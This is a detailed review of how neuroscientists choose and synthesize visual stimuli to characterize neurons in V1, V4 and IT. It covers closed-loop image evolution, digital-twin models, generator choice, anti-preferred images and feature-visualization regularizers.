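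Olshausen and Field use the term "ecological deviance" for the gap between what the models predict and how neurons respond when an animal sees natural scenes. The models explained about 30–40% of the variation in V1 responses. They also missed some bursts of firing and predicted others that did not occur. These errors are harder to fix than a predicted response that is merely too small.

The 85% comes from multiplying two of these estimates. If researchers have adequately sampled 40% of the neurons and can explain about 35% of the variation in their responses, they can account for 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14, or roughly 15%, of V1, which leaves 85% unexplained. This calculation is rough because the 40% depends mostly on inferred firing rates. It also treats every unsampled neuron as wholly unexplained, although some may behave just like the sampled ones, and it equates understanding a neuron with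 predicting its responses.

### Testing the models on natural scenes

Carandini and colleagues hold that we know what the visual system does once we can predict its response to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. In one retinal cell, a simple model with a single filter and a curve captured 81% of the variance in the response to new white noise, though it would have done much worse if the contrast had changed. In V1, a more elaborate model fitted to movies that simulated natural viewing captured about 20% of the total variance. Excluding noise that no model could predict, the best available figure was about 40%. In V4, an area between V1 and IT, a preliminary figure was 10%.

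These figures come from different stimuli and different measures, so they are only loosely comparable. The decline would be expected if simple stimuli become less informative further from the eye, but it could also reflect unfinished modelling. Apparently nobody had yet combined the known nonlinear mechanisms of V1 in one model and tested it on natural movies. Simple stimuli also had not misled researchers about every V1 cell. For the best-predicted cell in one study, a simple cell in a ferret, a linear model based on its receptive field predicted responses to 500 photographs with a correlation of 0.73, and the most effective photograph contained the kind of border that the map predicted, with light and dark reversed.

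More flexible models have not closed the gap. In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019) trained a deep network to predict the responses of 355 neurons in monkey V1 to natural images. After correcting for noise, the average correlation was 0.556, or roughly 31% of the explainable variance. For neurons that fired more than 5 spikes per second, it was 0.69, or about 48%. Kindel and colleagues deliberately did not filter the neurons by how well they responded, whereas the laboratory that made the recordings had reported on a selected 207 of 392. The difference between the two correlations suggests that selecting active cells makes models look more accurate, as well as making the population look more active.

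A large survey in mice also supports the worry about sampling. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* notes that much of the foundational work on vision used stimuli that experimenters had tuned by hand to each neuron. The Observatory instead used a standard set of stimuli to record from more than 60,000 neurons. According to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don’t Work the Way We Thought*, fewer than 10% followed the textbook model. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably to some stimuli, but in more specialized ways than the model predicts, and the rest did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the set. These results may not carry over to cats or monkeys, and a fixed stimulus set will miss some cells that an experimenter could have driven with hand-tuned stimuli. Still, the result fits Olshausen and Field's suspicion that the textbook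 cells are a minority.

### Face cells

Face cells, neurons in IT that respond more to faces than to other objects, are a good test of what researchers can miss when they pick a stimulus category by hand. To find them, researchers record a cell's responses to faces and to other objects and compute an index such as d′, the difference between the two average responses divided by their typical standard deviation. The cutoff can be quite low. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses d′ ≥ 0.2, and just over half the cells recorded in two face-selective regions of monkey cortex passed it. If responses to faces and objects are normally distributed with equal spread, a cell at this cutoff responds more to a random face than to a random object only 56% of the time.

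The preference for faces is real, and in many cells it is much stronger than this. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* tested recording sites in the face-selective regions of four monkeys with 700 varied photographs, most of which did not prominently feature a face. On average, the sites still responded most strongly to the photographs with prominent faces, and the mean d′ ranged from 1.46 to 3.71 across the monkeys.

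The usual experiments could hardly have contradicted the claim that these cells encode only faces, because once researchers had labelled a cell a face cell, they studied it almost exclusively with faces. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* (2023), Vinken, Prince and colleagues instead showed cells in and around the face regions hundreds of other objects. Each cell responded to these objects to varying degrees, and the pattern of its responses predicted how strongly it preferred faces. The pattern also gave information about the cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not. Features from networks trained to classify objects in general accounted for the relationship, but colour and simple shape did not. Vinken and colleagues conclude that a face cell is tuned to a direction in a general space of object properties, and that faces happen to lie far along it.

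The way researchers present objects matters too. Face cells generally do not respond to bodies shown in isolation. But *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that in complex natural scenes, the cells also respond to the place where a body indicates a face should be, even if something else is there. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* examines objects that people see as faces, and traces the cells' responses mainly to the parts that stand in for eyes. Such a part might be an egg yolk, so a cell can respond to it when no face is present.

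Shi and colleagues then compared tuning to faces with tuning to objects, using 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each image by 60 numbers taken from an image classifier, and fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to each cell's responses, separately for faces and for objects. If face cells follow Vinken and colleagues' account, the two sets of weights should agree. They were essentially unrelated, and the weights fitted to faces explained none of the variation in responses to objects.

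Shi and colleagues found that the tuning changed during each brief presentation. A neuron that computes a fixed nonlinear function of the image could produce the mismatch, as the previous section's argument suggests, but not this change. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two sets of weights were similar. After that, 62% of the cells in one region reversed their tuning to the main dimensions for faces, though not for objects. Vinken and colleagues' general code therefore seems to describe the early response to a face, and a face-specific code the later one. Averaging over the whole response mixes the two codes, so conclusions depend on the choice of time window as well as the choice of stimuli.

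Shi and colleagues interpret the switch as a move from detecting a face to telling faces apart, and faces reconstructed from the later responses did contain more information about identity. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist quoted in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), thinks the switch could also reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience.

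### A microprocessor that plays Donkey Kong

These methods are hard to judge on a brain because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried them on a system engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that powered the Apple I, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

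Jonas and Kording counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, and plotted how often it switched against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors had strong tuning curves. The tuned transistors they show have no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness, though a neuroscientist might have called them brightness detectors. Brightness and transistor activity probably both changed with the stage of the game, and observing only three games gave no way to separate the two.

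Removing transistors did not help much either. Of the 3,510, Jonas and Kording could remove 1,565 one at a time with no effect on any game, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and these included apparent "Donkey Kong transistors". Such transistors are parts of general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that a particular game uses, and the list would probably change with a fourth game.

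A chip's parts are much less redundant than a brain's, but a chip is also deterministic, far smaller, and built from only one type of transistor, so in several respects it should have been easier to understand. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as the same sum at every step.

### The case for artificial stimuli

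In *In praise of artifice* (2005), Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon defend the use of controlled, artificial stimuli. An edge in a photograph comes with shading, texture and other edges that tend to run parallel to it, so if a neuron fires, the researcher can't easily tell which feature caused the response. A well-designed artificial stimulus changes one feature and holds the rest constant. They argue that natural images are useful mainly for testing models already developed through simpler experiments.

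Carandini and colleagues cite a precedent for using hand-picked stimuli. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a nerve cell produces a spike by holding its voltage at fixed levels, which never happens in a living animal. If they had injected realistic, fluctuating currents instead, they would probably not have arrived at their equations. The approach has also worked in vision. Researchers studying the relay station between the eye and V1 used gratings to measure how neurons adjust to brightness and contrast, then fixed those values in a model. When they showed the neurons clips from Disney's *Tarzan* and from a camera on a cat's head, the model predicted the responses better than a linear one did, even though both had only two parameters left to fit.

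That success depended on already knowing which mechanisms to isolate. Researchers can use gratings to measure how a cell adjusts to contrast once they suspect that it does, but gratings could not have led Gross to try a hand as a stimulus. Carandini and colleagues disagree among themselves about how far the approach extends, and they acknowledge that characterizing neurons beyond V1 with gratings could become hopeless. In such areas, researchers may first have to try a wide range of complex images to find out what is worth controlling.

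## Closed-loop synthesis: letting the neuron steer the stimulus

The reduction method could only simplify objects that the experimenters already had. Closed-loop synthesis removes this limit by generating new images from a neuron's responses to earlier ones, aiming for a stronger response each time. Researchers can use the recorded spikes directly to choose which images to keep and alter, without a model of the neuron. Alternatively, they can fit a model that predicts the neuron's responses, use it to search for the image with the strongest predicted response, and then test that image on the animal.

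### Evolving images from spikes alone

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced XDream, a method of the first kind. Other laboratories had already let neurons in V4 and IT guide a search, but over a narrower range of shapes, such as solid forms defined by their curvature and orientation. XDream uses an image generator, a network that turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture. The generator learned from more than a million photographs, so its pictures contain contours, colours and textures rather than the static that random pixels would give.

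The first 40 vectors produce random grey textures. Each round then has five steps:

1. The generator turns the 40 vectors into 40 images.
2. The monkey fixates on a spot while a screen shows each image once, for 100 milliseconds, over the neuron's receptive field.
3. The computer scores each image by the neuron's firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears, minus the background rate.
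4. The ten vectors with the highest scores pass unchanged into the next round.
5. The algorithm makes 30 new vectors. Each takes about three quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from another, and each number then has a 25% chance of a random change.

Images with higher scores are more likely to become parents. If zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which image i's score exceeds the round's average, its probability of selection is

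pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/2) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/2).

An image one standard deviation above average is therefore about 1.65 times as likely to become a parent as an average image. This fairly mild preference helps because an image can score high by luck on a single presentation. The monkey also sees the top ten images again in the next round, when a lucky burst of spikes is unlikely to recur.

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 of these experiments, each up to 250 rounds long, on IT recording sites in six monkeys. Firing in response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of the experiments. The average increase was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. To check for adaptation, the researchers also showed reference images throughout, and responses to these stayed level or changed only slightly.

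One neuron at first responded more to the reference images than to the synthetic ones, but came to respond more to the synthetic ones as the search went on. The researchers repeated the search on different days, and each time it ended with a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown region with several dark spots. When they later showed the neuron 2,550 natural images, five of the ten most effective showed a monkey's head and torso. This agreement is reassuring because the search had started from grey textures and used only spike counts.

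An evolved image can also help predict a neuron's responses to other images. Ponce and colleagues used an image classifier to find photographs similar to, moderately similar to, or very different from the evolved images of neurons in three monkeys. The similar photographs drove the neurons more than the other two groups did, though less than the evolved images themselves.

### Testing the search on artificial units

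Nobody knows the best possible image for an IT neuron, so it is hard to tell how close a search came to it. For some artificial units, the best image can be calculated and compared with the search's result. Each unit in the first layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier, computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small patch, so its best input has each colour value at its maximum where the weight is positive and at zero where it is negative. XDream's images resembled these calculated inputs. Ponce and colleagues also built artificial "neurons" that responded more the closer an image came to one chosen target. The search found recognizable approximations of the targets, which included a Monet painting and a photograph of Neptune.

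There is no such formula for deeper units, so Xiao and Kreiman compared the synthesized images with the best of more than 1.4 million photographs. Their goldfish unit, which responded far more strongly to its synthesized image than to any photograph, was fairly typical. They tested 100 units in each of four layers in several networks, and the synthesized images generally drew stronger responses than the best photograph, except in the early layers of two networks. Even a huge collection of photographs can therefore miss a unit's strongest stimuli, though the synthesized images may not be the strongest either.

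Xiao and Kreiman also repeated the search from different starting points. The final activations were usually within about 10% of each other, but the images differed. In deep layers, an image generated halfway between two of these images activated the unit less than either one. A deep unit may therefore have several separate peaks, and a single preferred image shows only one of them.

Real neurons are noisy, so Xiao and Kreiman also simulated units that fired spikes at random times, with the average number set by the unit's activation. When a good photograph produced only five spikes on average, responses to repeated showings of the same image had a correlation of 0.08. The search still found images that activated about half the units more strongly than any of the photographs did, in all but the deepest layer tested. Two algorithms that estimate which direction to move in did better than the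 genetic algorithm on deep units without noise, but neither did better with noise, and one often failed to find good images.

These tests also showed a weakness of choosing stimuli by category. When Xiao and Kreiman sampled photographs at random, the highest activation grew only slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of photographs. For late-layer units, sampling from ten random categories gave clearly lower maximum activations than sampling the same number of photographs from the whole collection. An experimenter who uses a few categories, such as faces, houses and tools, has a similar problem, although a good guess about which categories matter would reduce it.

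### Fitting a digital twin first

Methods of the second kind use a digital twin, a model fitted to recorded responses that predicts how a neuron would respond to new images. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, built such models for V1 neurons in five mice. They call the whole cycle of recording, modelling, synthesis and testing an inception loop.

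On the first day, the researchers showed each mouse 5,000 grey photographs once and another 100 ten times each. They used a microscope to record the activity of more than 2,000 neurons through a fluorescent signal. Overnight, they trained a network to predict the responses. The network extracted image features in layers shared by all the neurons, then combined those features using separate weights for each neuron. It also took account of the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. Its predictions reached 78% of the maximum accuracy possible given the noise in the responses.

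They then started from an image s of random noise and repeatedly changed it to raise the predicted response r̂:

s ← s + η∇ₛr̂(s).

The gradient ∇ₛr̂ measures how a small change in each pixel affects the prediction, and η sets the step size. For images of 64 by 36 pixels, one calculation gives the adjustments for all 2,304 pixels, whereas XDream finds useful changes by trial and error. The researchers blurred the image after each step and averaged the gradient over four separately trained networks to suppress meaningless fine speckle. The result is the neuron's most exciting image. Over the following days, they found the same neurons again and tested them with these images.

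The images that most excited the mouse neurons looked quite different from the Gabor patterns that the textbook account predicts for V1. A Gabor is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges, whereas many of these images had sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dots or curved strokes. The energy model of complex cells also predicts a Gabor, because at a fixed contrast its best image is a mixture of its two striped patches, which is itself a Gabor.

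Walker and Sinz also used the digital twin to find each neuron's best Gabor, then showed one of the mice both the Gabor and the most exciting image. Of 150 neurons, 131 responded more strongly to the most exciting image, 93 of them significantly so. Only two responded significantly more strongly to the Gabor.

This is strong evidence that Gabors are not the best stimuli for many mouse V1 neurons, but it can't show how common such neurons are. Walker and Sinz started with neurons that responded reliably and that both the network and a linear model predicted fairly well, then chose those for which the network most outperformed the linear model. We would most expect these neurons to depart from the textbook account.

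A most exciting image is also a poor replacement for a linear receptive field. When Walker and Sinz used each as the weights of a linear model, the receptive field predicted the neurons' responses better. A linear fit summarizes how the response changes across the whole stimulus set, while the most exciting image identifies a single peak in that response.

### Synthesis in V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, applied the model-based approach to monkey V4. They generated images that pushed chosen recording sites beyond their natural activity levels. They also tried to control whole populations, driving different sites differently at the same time. They describe this control as unprecedented but not yet perfect. The test is demanding because the model has to predict responses to images unlike ordinary photographs.

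The models began as networks trained to label more than a million images. The team told MIT News that such models are useful whether or not anyone understands how they work. Carandini and colleagues' standard for knowing a visual area is the ability to predict its responses to arbitrary images. By that standard, knowledge of V4 is improving, but a good prediction from a large network doesn't give a short description of what a site encodes.

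Recording from many neurons at once creates another problem, because usually no single image drives them all to their maximum. Adept, which Cowley and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Adaptive Stimulus Selection for Optimizing Neural Population Responses*, therefore chooses images for their effect on the whole population. It uses features from an image classifier to predict which images in an existing collection will be effective. In monkey V4, its choices produced average responses 20% larger than randomly chosen natural images did, and the responses were also more varied, though random images are a fairly easy baseline to beat. Because Adept selects images instead of synthesizing them, it needs no image generator, but it can't find a feature that is missing from its collection.

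*Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* applies inception loops to more than 1,200 neurons from two monkeys. In each session, the monkey saw at least 9,000 greyscale photographs. The researchers took a network already trained to classify images and fitted only its last stage to each neuron. Its predictions correlated with the neurons' mean responses at 0.43 on average. The most exciting images included fur-like textures, comb-like patterns, grids, curves and shapes resembling eyes.

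The researchers tested some of these images on the living animal the same day. They compared each one with the seven most effective crops the model could find in 5,000 new photographs, matched for size, position and contrast. On average, the synthesized images drove the neurons more strongly. The model also predicted responses to the synthesized images and the crops about as well as responses to ordinary photographs, with a correlation of 0.61 in both cases. But this test covered only 55 neurons in one monkey, fewer than 5% of the total, and the researchers had selected them because the model predicted their responses well.

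A reviewer of the V4 study pointed out that the researchers had tried only one network architecture, so the images could partly reflect that network and its training data. The test on the living animal partly addresses this concern, because an image that reflected only the network would be unlikely to drive the neuron more strongly than well-matched photographs. Another network could still produce a different image that worked equally well. The reviewer also questioned the finding that V4 neurons fall into groups resembling those in artificial vision networks. This comparison is somewhat circular because the images came from a model built on such a network.

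The researchers inserted each probe at right angles to the cortical surface, so neurons from the same session lay roughly above one another. Human observers compared nine most exciting images from one session with nine from assorted sessions, and judged the first set more consistent 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. This result is harder to attribute to the network, because the underlying image classifier was the same for every session and doesn't obviously explain why neighbouring neurons should have similar images.

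### Trials, accuracy and trust in the model

The model-based approach needs far less recording time per neuron. A full XDream run of 250 rounds takes more than 80 minutes for one recording site, with about 10,000 synthetic and 10,000 reference presentations at roughly a quarter of a second each. Walker and Sinz's first day took about 90 minutes, with 6,000 presentations at about 0.9 seconds each, but it produced data on more than 2,000 neurons. They then had to find the same neurons again on later days. In the V4 study, the probes were reinserted for each session, so the researchers had to fit the model and test its images before the session ended.

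XDream can also work with several neurons at once by optimizing their average response. Ponce and colleagues did this in three monkeys with arrays of up to 32 sites, and firing rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites in the three animals. This method produces one image that suits the group as a whole, while an inception loop produces a separate image for each neuron.

The main risk with a digital twin is that it may be wrong about images unlike those used to fit it. Gradient ascent makes this worse because an image whose response the model greatly overestimates looks like a success until researchers test it on the real neuron. Ponce and colleagues compared the two approaches at two sites in one monkey. They fitted a model to responses to natural images, used it to generate new images, and showed these to the monkey along with images from XDream. The XDream images drove the sites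 significantly more. The model had predicted responses to natural images reasonably well, but it overestimated responses to its own images and underestimated responses to XDream's.

XDream's developers ran this comparison, and they used a fairly simple model, a weighted sum of one classifier layer's activations. The digital twins for mouse V1 and monkey V4 did much better in tests. For the 750 mouse neurons, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses to the synthesized images was 0.68. A model can therefore generalize to images it helped to create, but good predictions for photographs don't guarantee this, so it is important to test the images on the animal.

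XDream avoids this problem because every score comes from a real response. It is limited by noise, the number of presentations, and the range of images its generator can produce. Xiao and Kreiman suggest combining the two approaches, using a model to propose good images and real responses to correct the model's mistakes. *Identifying and adaptively perturbing compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley et al., 2022) used closed-loop experiments to collect training data for a model of V4. The model predicted responses accurately, but its 90 million parameters were too many to interpret.

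### What earlier stimulus sets missed

In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran the largest set of synthesis experiments, with 252 across several visual areas in two monkeys. Their method was like XDream but used a different search algorithm. They compared the final images with reference images chosen because they drove the site strongly. The table shows how often synthesized images did significantly better than natural or reference images in three studies.

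| Study | Area | Comparison images | Synthesized images significantly stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | V1/V2 border, monkey | chosen to suit the site | 59 of 64 experiments |
| Rose and colleagues | V4, monkey | chosen to suit the site | 42 of 58 experiments |
| Rose and colleagues | IT, monkey | chosen to suit the site | 76 of 130 experiments |
| Ponce and colleagues | IT, monkey | reference images | 24 of 46 experiments |
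| Walker and Sinz | V1, mouse | best patch from 5,000 photographs | 52 of 150 neurons |

The studies used different criteria. Rose and colleagues, for example, compared average responses, while Ponce and colleagues compared the strongest ones. Natural images did significantly better in one of Ponce and colleagues' experiments and for 11 of Walker and Sinz's neurons. In the other cases where synthetic images did not do better, those two studies found no clear difference. Synthesis therefore often beats good photographs, but far less reliably than it does in artificial networks.

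Synthesized images won least often in IT, which is surprising because one might expect hand-picked stimuli to be least adequate there. One explanation is that photographs of faces and bodies already contain much of what IT neurons respond to. The search may also be harder in IT. In Rose and colleagues' experiments, it took about 17 rounds to reach half the final response in IT, compared with about 11 at the V1/V2 border.

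For the mouse neurons, the digital twin predicted that, on average, only 1.6% of 5,000 natural patches would evoke more than half the response to the most exciting image, and that 0.04%, or about two patches, would evoke more than three quarters. A search through thousands of photographs can therefore find some that evoke a response fairly close to that of the synthesized image, but a small set could easily miss them. If a neuron matches this average, there is about a 45% chance that none of 50 random patches would evoke more than half the maximum response.

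Some of the images that evolved in IT had no obvious name. One site repeatedly produced a small black square, and another produced what Ponce and colleagues described as "something black with orange below". Experimenters choosing categories in advance would have had no reason to include either. Photographs of whole objects can also hide such features. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, which compares images from two generators, gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A researcher looking for a category that includes all three would probably not find one.

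In one of the few experiments where natural images drove the site more strongly than synthesized ones, the best photographs showed a person in a protective mask and gown who cared for the monkeys every day. These photographs evoked only four more spikes per second than the synthesized images, which also bore some resemblance to the masked figure. The laboratory happened to have the photographs, but a standard stimulus set would not have included them.

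Many results agree with earlier findings. In regions earlier tests had linked to faces, some sites produced face-like images, and one produced a single dark spot on a tan background, much like the single eye that other researchers had found effective there. A site in a region linked to places produced straight-edged shapes. Rose and colleagues found that sites at the V1/V2 border often produced colourless contours, IT sites produced features like those of faces, bodies and fruit, and V4 sites produced something in between. Gabors also modulated far more sites at the V1/V2 border than in IT. Even at that border, though, the best photograph usually drove a site more than the best simple artificial pattern.

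Ponce and colleagues also ran XDream on four sites in monkey V1, and mixed gratings in with the synthetic images to measure each site's orientation tuning separately. The orientations in the synthesized images had an average correlation of 0.59 with that tuning, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data, so the search can recover a preference that a standard test also finds. But they compared only orientation, which could not show whether the sites also responded to corners or checkerboards, as many of the mouse neurons did.

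Synthesized images can change how tolerant a neuron appears, as well as which stimulus it appears to prefer. IT neurons are known for tolerance, meaning they tend to rank images in the same order when the images move, rotate or change size. Ponce and colleagues tested this in two monkeys with three natural and three synthesized images per neuron. The ranking was more consistent for the natural images than for the synthesized ones, which evoked stronger responses. A researcher who tests tolerance only with moderately effective photographs may therefore overestimate how well it holds for the images that drive the neuron most.

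## What the image generator and the search goal still assume

An experimenter can run a closed-loop search without first guessing what a neuron prefers, but the choice of image generator and search goal still limits the result. The search can only return images that the generator can produce, and it only looks for images that serve its goal, which is usually the highest average firing rate.

### Two generators, one neuron

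In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce showed how much the choice of generator matters by running the same search with two of them. One was DeePSim, which XDream also used. DeePSim's images are textures and fragments that rarely look like photographs. The other was BigGAN, which produces a realistic picture of an object from 256 numbers, whereas DeePSim uses 4,096. Half of BigGAN's numbers set the kind of object, and the other half set details such as its size and the viewing angle.

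BigGAN's pictures are much more realistic than DeePSim's, but its range is narrower. When the researchers tried to reproduce random photographs with each generator, DeePSim came much closer, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the photograph showed.

The researchers recorded from two monkeys with electrodes in V1, V4 and posterior IT (PIT). In each session, they chose one recording site and used its firing rate to steer both searches at once. They mixed the two sets of images so that a drifting electrode or a tired monkey would affect both searches. A search succeeded if firing in two consecutive rounds was significantly higher than in the first two. They obtained 154 usable sessions.

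| Area | Sessions | Successful with DeePSim (textures) | Successful with BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

An experimenter who used only DeePSim would conclude that neurons become harder to drive further along the visual pathway, since the success rate falls from 100% in V1 to 63% in PIT, but one who used only BigGAN would conclude that they become easier to drive.

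The counts exaggerate the contrast a little. With a more lenient statistical threshold, two of the ten BigGAN searches in V1 also succeeded. BigGAN's first images also evoked more firing than DeePSim's in all three areas, which left less room for improvement. But the final responses show a similar pattern. In the V4 sessions where both searches succeeded, the final textures evoked 90% of the session's highest response on average, and the final objects 78%. In PIT, both figures were 82%.

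It is less clear which difference between the generators matters. They differ in architecture, training and number of dimensions, as well as in how much their images look like textures or objects. If BigGAN were only harder to search, DeePSim should have outperformed it everywhere, but it did not in PIT. Most sites also picked up several neurons at once, so the results describe small clusters better than single cells.

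Tests on artificial networks would have predicted the result in PIT poorly. When the researchers ran the paired searches on artificial units, DeePSim produced higher activations in every layer, even the final one, whose units represent object categories.

### Different pictures with something in common

The two searches often produced pictures that looked quite different overall. For one PIT site, the DeePSim search produced a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search produced a bird-like creature on grass. Both pictures evoked about the same firing rate, and the bird's neck had a curved edge much like the one in the brown surface. For another site, one search produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and the other produced a patchwork of colours with an orange-red spot in the same place.

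Such a site may be polysemantic, responding to two unrelated things. Or it may respond to a small local feature, which each generator surrounds with whatever it usually produces. In the second case, a researcher who saw only the BigGAN image might describe the site as a bird detector.

To test this, the researchers used features from an image classifier to predict firing from each part of the image, then compared the resulting maps for the two searches. Maps from the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, against 0.004 for maps from different sites. The difference is statistically clear and supports the idea of a shared local feature, but 0.13 is low, so the result is evidence of an average tendency across sites and does not justify assuming that any particular pair of images shares a feature.

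### Bells and ramps

Paired searches also bear on an older dispute about the shape of tuning curves. Some studies of face cells found ramps, where firing keeps rising as a face becomes more extreme along some dimension, which suggests that the neuron measures position along an axis. Wang and Ponce had earlier found smooth bell-shaped curves around the images their searches produced, which suggests that the neuron responds most strongly to a particular point.

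In the 2026 study, they took the final BigGAN vector z* from a search and moved away from it in a straight line, along a direction v. They then measured the response

r(α) = f(G(z* + αv)),

where G is the generator, f is the site's firing rate and α is the distance moved. From a peak, the response falls in both directions and the curve is a bell. From partway up the hill, the same neuron can produce a ramp, just as a narrow range of stimuli can make a bell look like a straight line.

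Across these 55 experiments in four monkeys, firing changed significantly along 445 of the 1,088 directions tested. After searches that raised firing strongly, 52% of these tuning curves were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps. After weak searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. The rest fitted neither description.

This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from how far the stimuli were from the neuron's peak. It does not settle the dispute, because the strong and weak searches mostly came from different sites, which may differ in other ways. A noisy site could make the search fail and also blur the curves measured afterwards. A better test would measure the same site along the same direction, once near its peak and once far from it.

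### What maximizing the response leaves out

Searching for the images that evoke a neuron's strongest response reveals little about the images that evoke its weakest. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) found that many neurons in monkey V4 have "anti-preferred" images, which push their firing below its resting level. The search would miss little if neurons instead stayed nearly silent until their preferred feature appeared.

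The first evidence came from the spread of responses to natural images. If most images evoke almost no response and a few evoke a strong one, the distribution has one long tail and a skewness of about 2 or more. A distribution with two similar tails has a skewness near 0. The median skewness was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons and 2.06 for units in a middle layer of an image classifier. The classifier units' median is higher partly because they set every negative value to zero, which removes the lower tail.

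Gondur and colleagues then fitted a model to each neuron, ran 500,000 photographs through it, and picked the ten with the highest predicted responses (preferred) and the ten with the lowest (anti-preferred). They showed these to the monkey in a later session. For the median neuron, the typical preferred image evoked more firing than 98.5% of randomly chosen photographs, while the typical anti-preferred image evoked more than only 5.5% of them did. The anti-preferred images also evoked less firing than the blank grey screen that followed them. These images were often as vivid as the preferred ones, so the low firing was not simply a response to a lack of detail.

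In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) report similar results from monkey V1 and V4 and from several areas of mouse visual cortex. They used digital twins to find each neuron's least exciting images, both by reversing the usual search and by screening 1.2 million photographs. A neuron's least exciting photographs resembled each other about as much as its most exciting ones did. This result was not inevitable, since the least exciting images for a simulated textbook complex cell had nothing obvious in common.

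These results apply to neurons that fire enough at rest for an image to reduce their firing. Karantzas and colleagues limited this analysis to neurons with a skewness below 2: 315 of the 443 well-modelled neurons in monkey V1 and 168 of the 205 in V4. Neurons with a higher skewness tended to have little resting activity, and the models could not reliably identify the images that drove them least. The study also relies heavily on predictions, which it tested against monkey recordings using only 75 photographs for V1 and 150 for V4. Gondur's follow-up recordings are therefore more direct evidence that chosen images suppress V4 neurons.

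Leaving out anti-preferred images makes it harder to predict a neuron's other responses. Gondur and colleagues trained small networks on different sets of images to imitate their V4 models, then tested them on random photographs. Networks trained only on preferred images did worse than those trained on random ones. With fewer than about 5,000 training images, a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred photographs worked better than random ones, but random photographs worked better with larger sets.

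Images synthesized to give the highest and lowest responses made a poor training set, probably because they were too unlike photographs and too similar to each other. The image that activates a neuron most strongly can therefore be a poor guide to the rest of its tuning, as it was in mouse V1.

The search goal also includes a time window. The paired searches scored each image by the average firing it evoked between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. In PIT, textures evoked stronger responses than objects from 50 to 90 milliseconds, but objects evoked the stronger responses from about 110 milliseconds. A search that scored only the early or only the late part of the window might well have favoured a different generator.

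### Activation maximization and its regularizers

Researchers who study artificial networks don't need a generator to make the search practical, because they can use gradient ascent on the unit itself, as Walker and Sinz did on a digital twin. This method is called activation maximization, and the image it produces is called a feature visualization. In principle, the search can reach any image.

The search goal still has to be chosen carefully. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), a widely used guide to the method, gives the example of a classifier's output for one category, such as "dog". The classifier computes a score for each category, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Maximizing the probability of "dog" may therefore produce an image that mainly lowers the scores of the other categories. Olah and colleagues found that maximizing the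 score itself produced better images.

The larger problem is that an unconstrained search usually produces fine, noisy patterns that strongly activate the unit but look meaningless to people. Olah and colleagues link these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to fool a network. They also attribute the patterns partly to layers that skip or merge neighbouring positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

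Researchers remove these patterns with regularizers, which are penalties or constraints that favour more natural-looking images. There are three main kinds:

- **Frequency penalties** discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image after each step. They also weaken real edges.
- **Random transformations** shift, rotate and resize the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep a high activation. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.
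- **Learned priors** use a model of real images, such as an image generator, to keep the result realistic. They give the most lifelike pictures, but it becomes hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the prior.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the hidden assumption explicit. A regularized search looks for the image x that maximizes s(x) − λR(x), where s is the unit's activation, R is the penalty and λ sets its strength. The same image also maximizes

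exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor works like a prior probability, an advance assumption about which images are likely. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels assumes that smooth images are likely. The finished picture depends on both factors, so a smooth picture is weak evidence that the unit prefers smooth things. The regularizers may also remove patterns that the network uses, including non-robust features.

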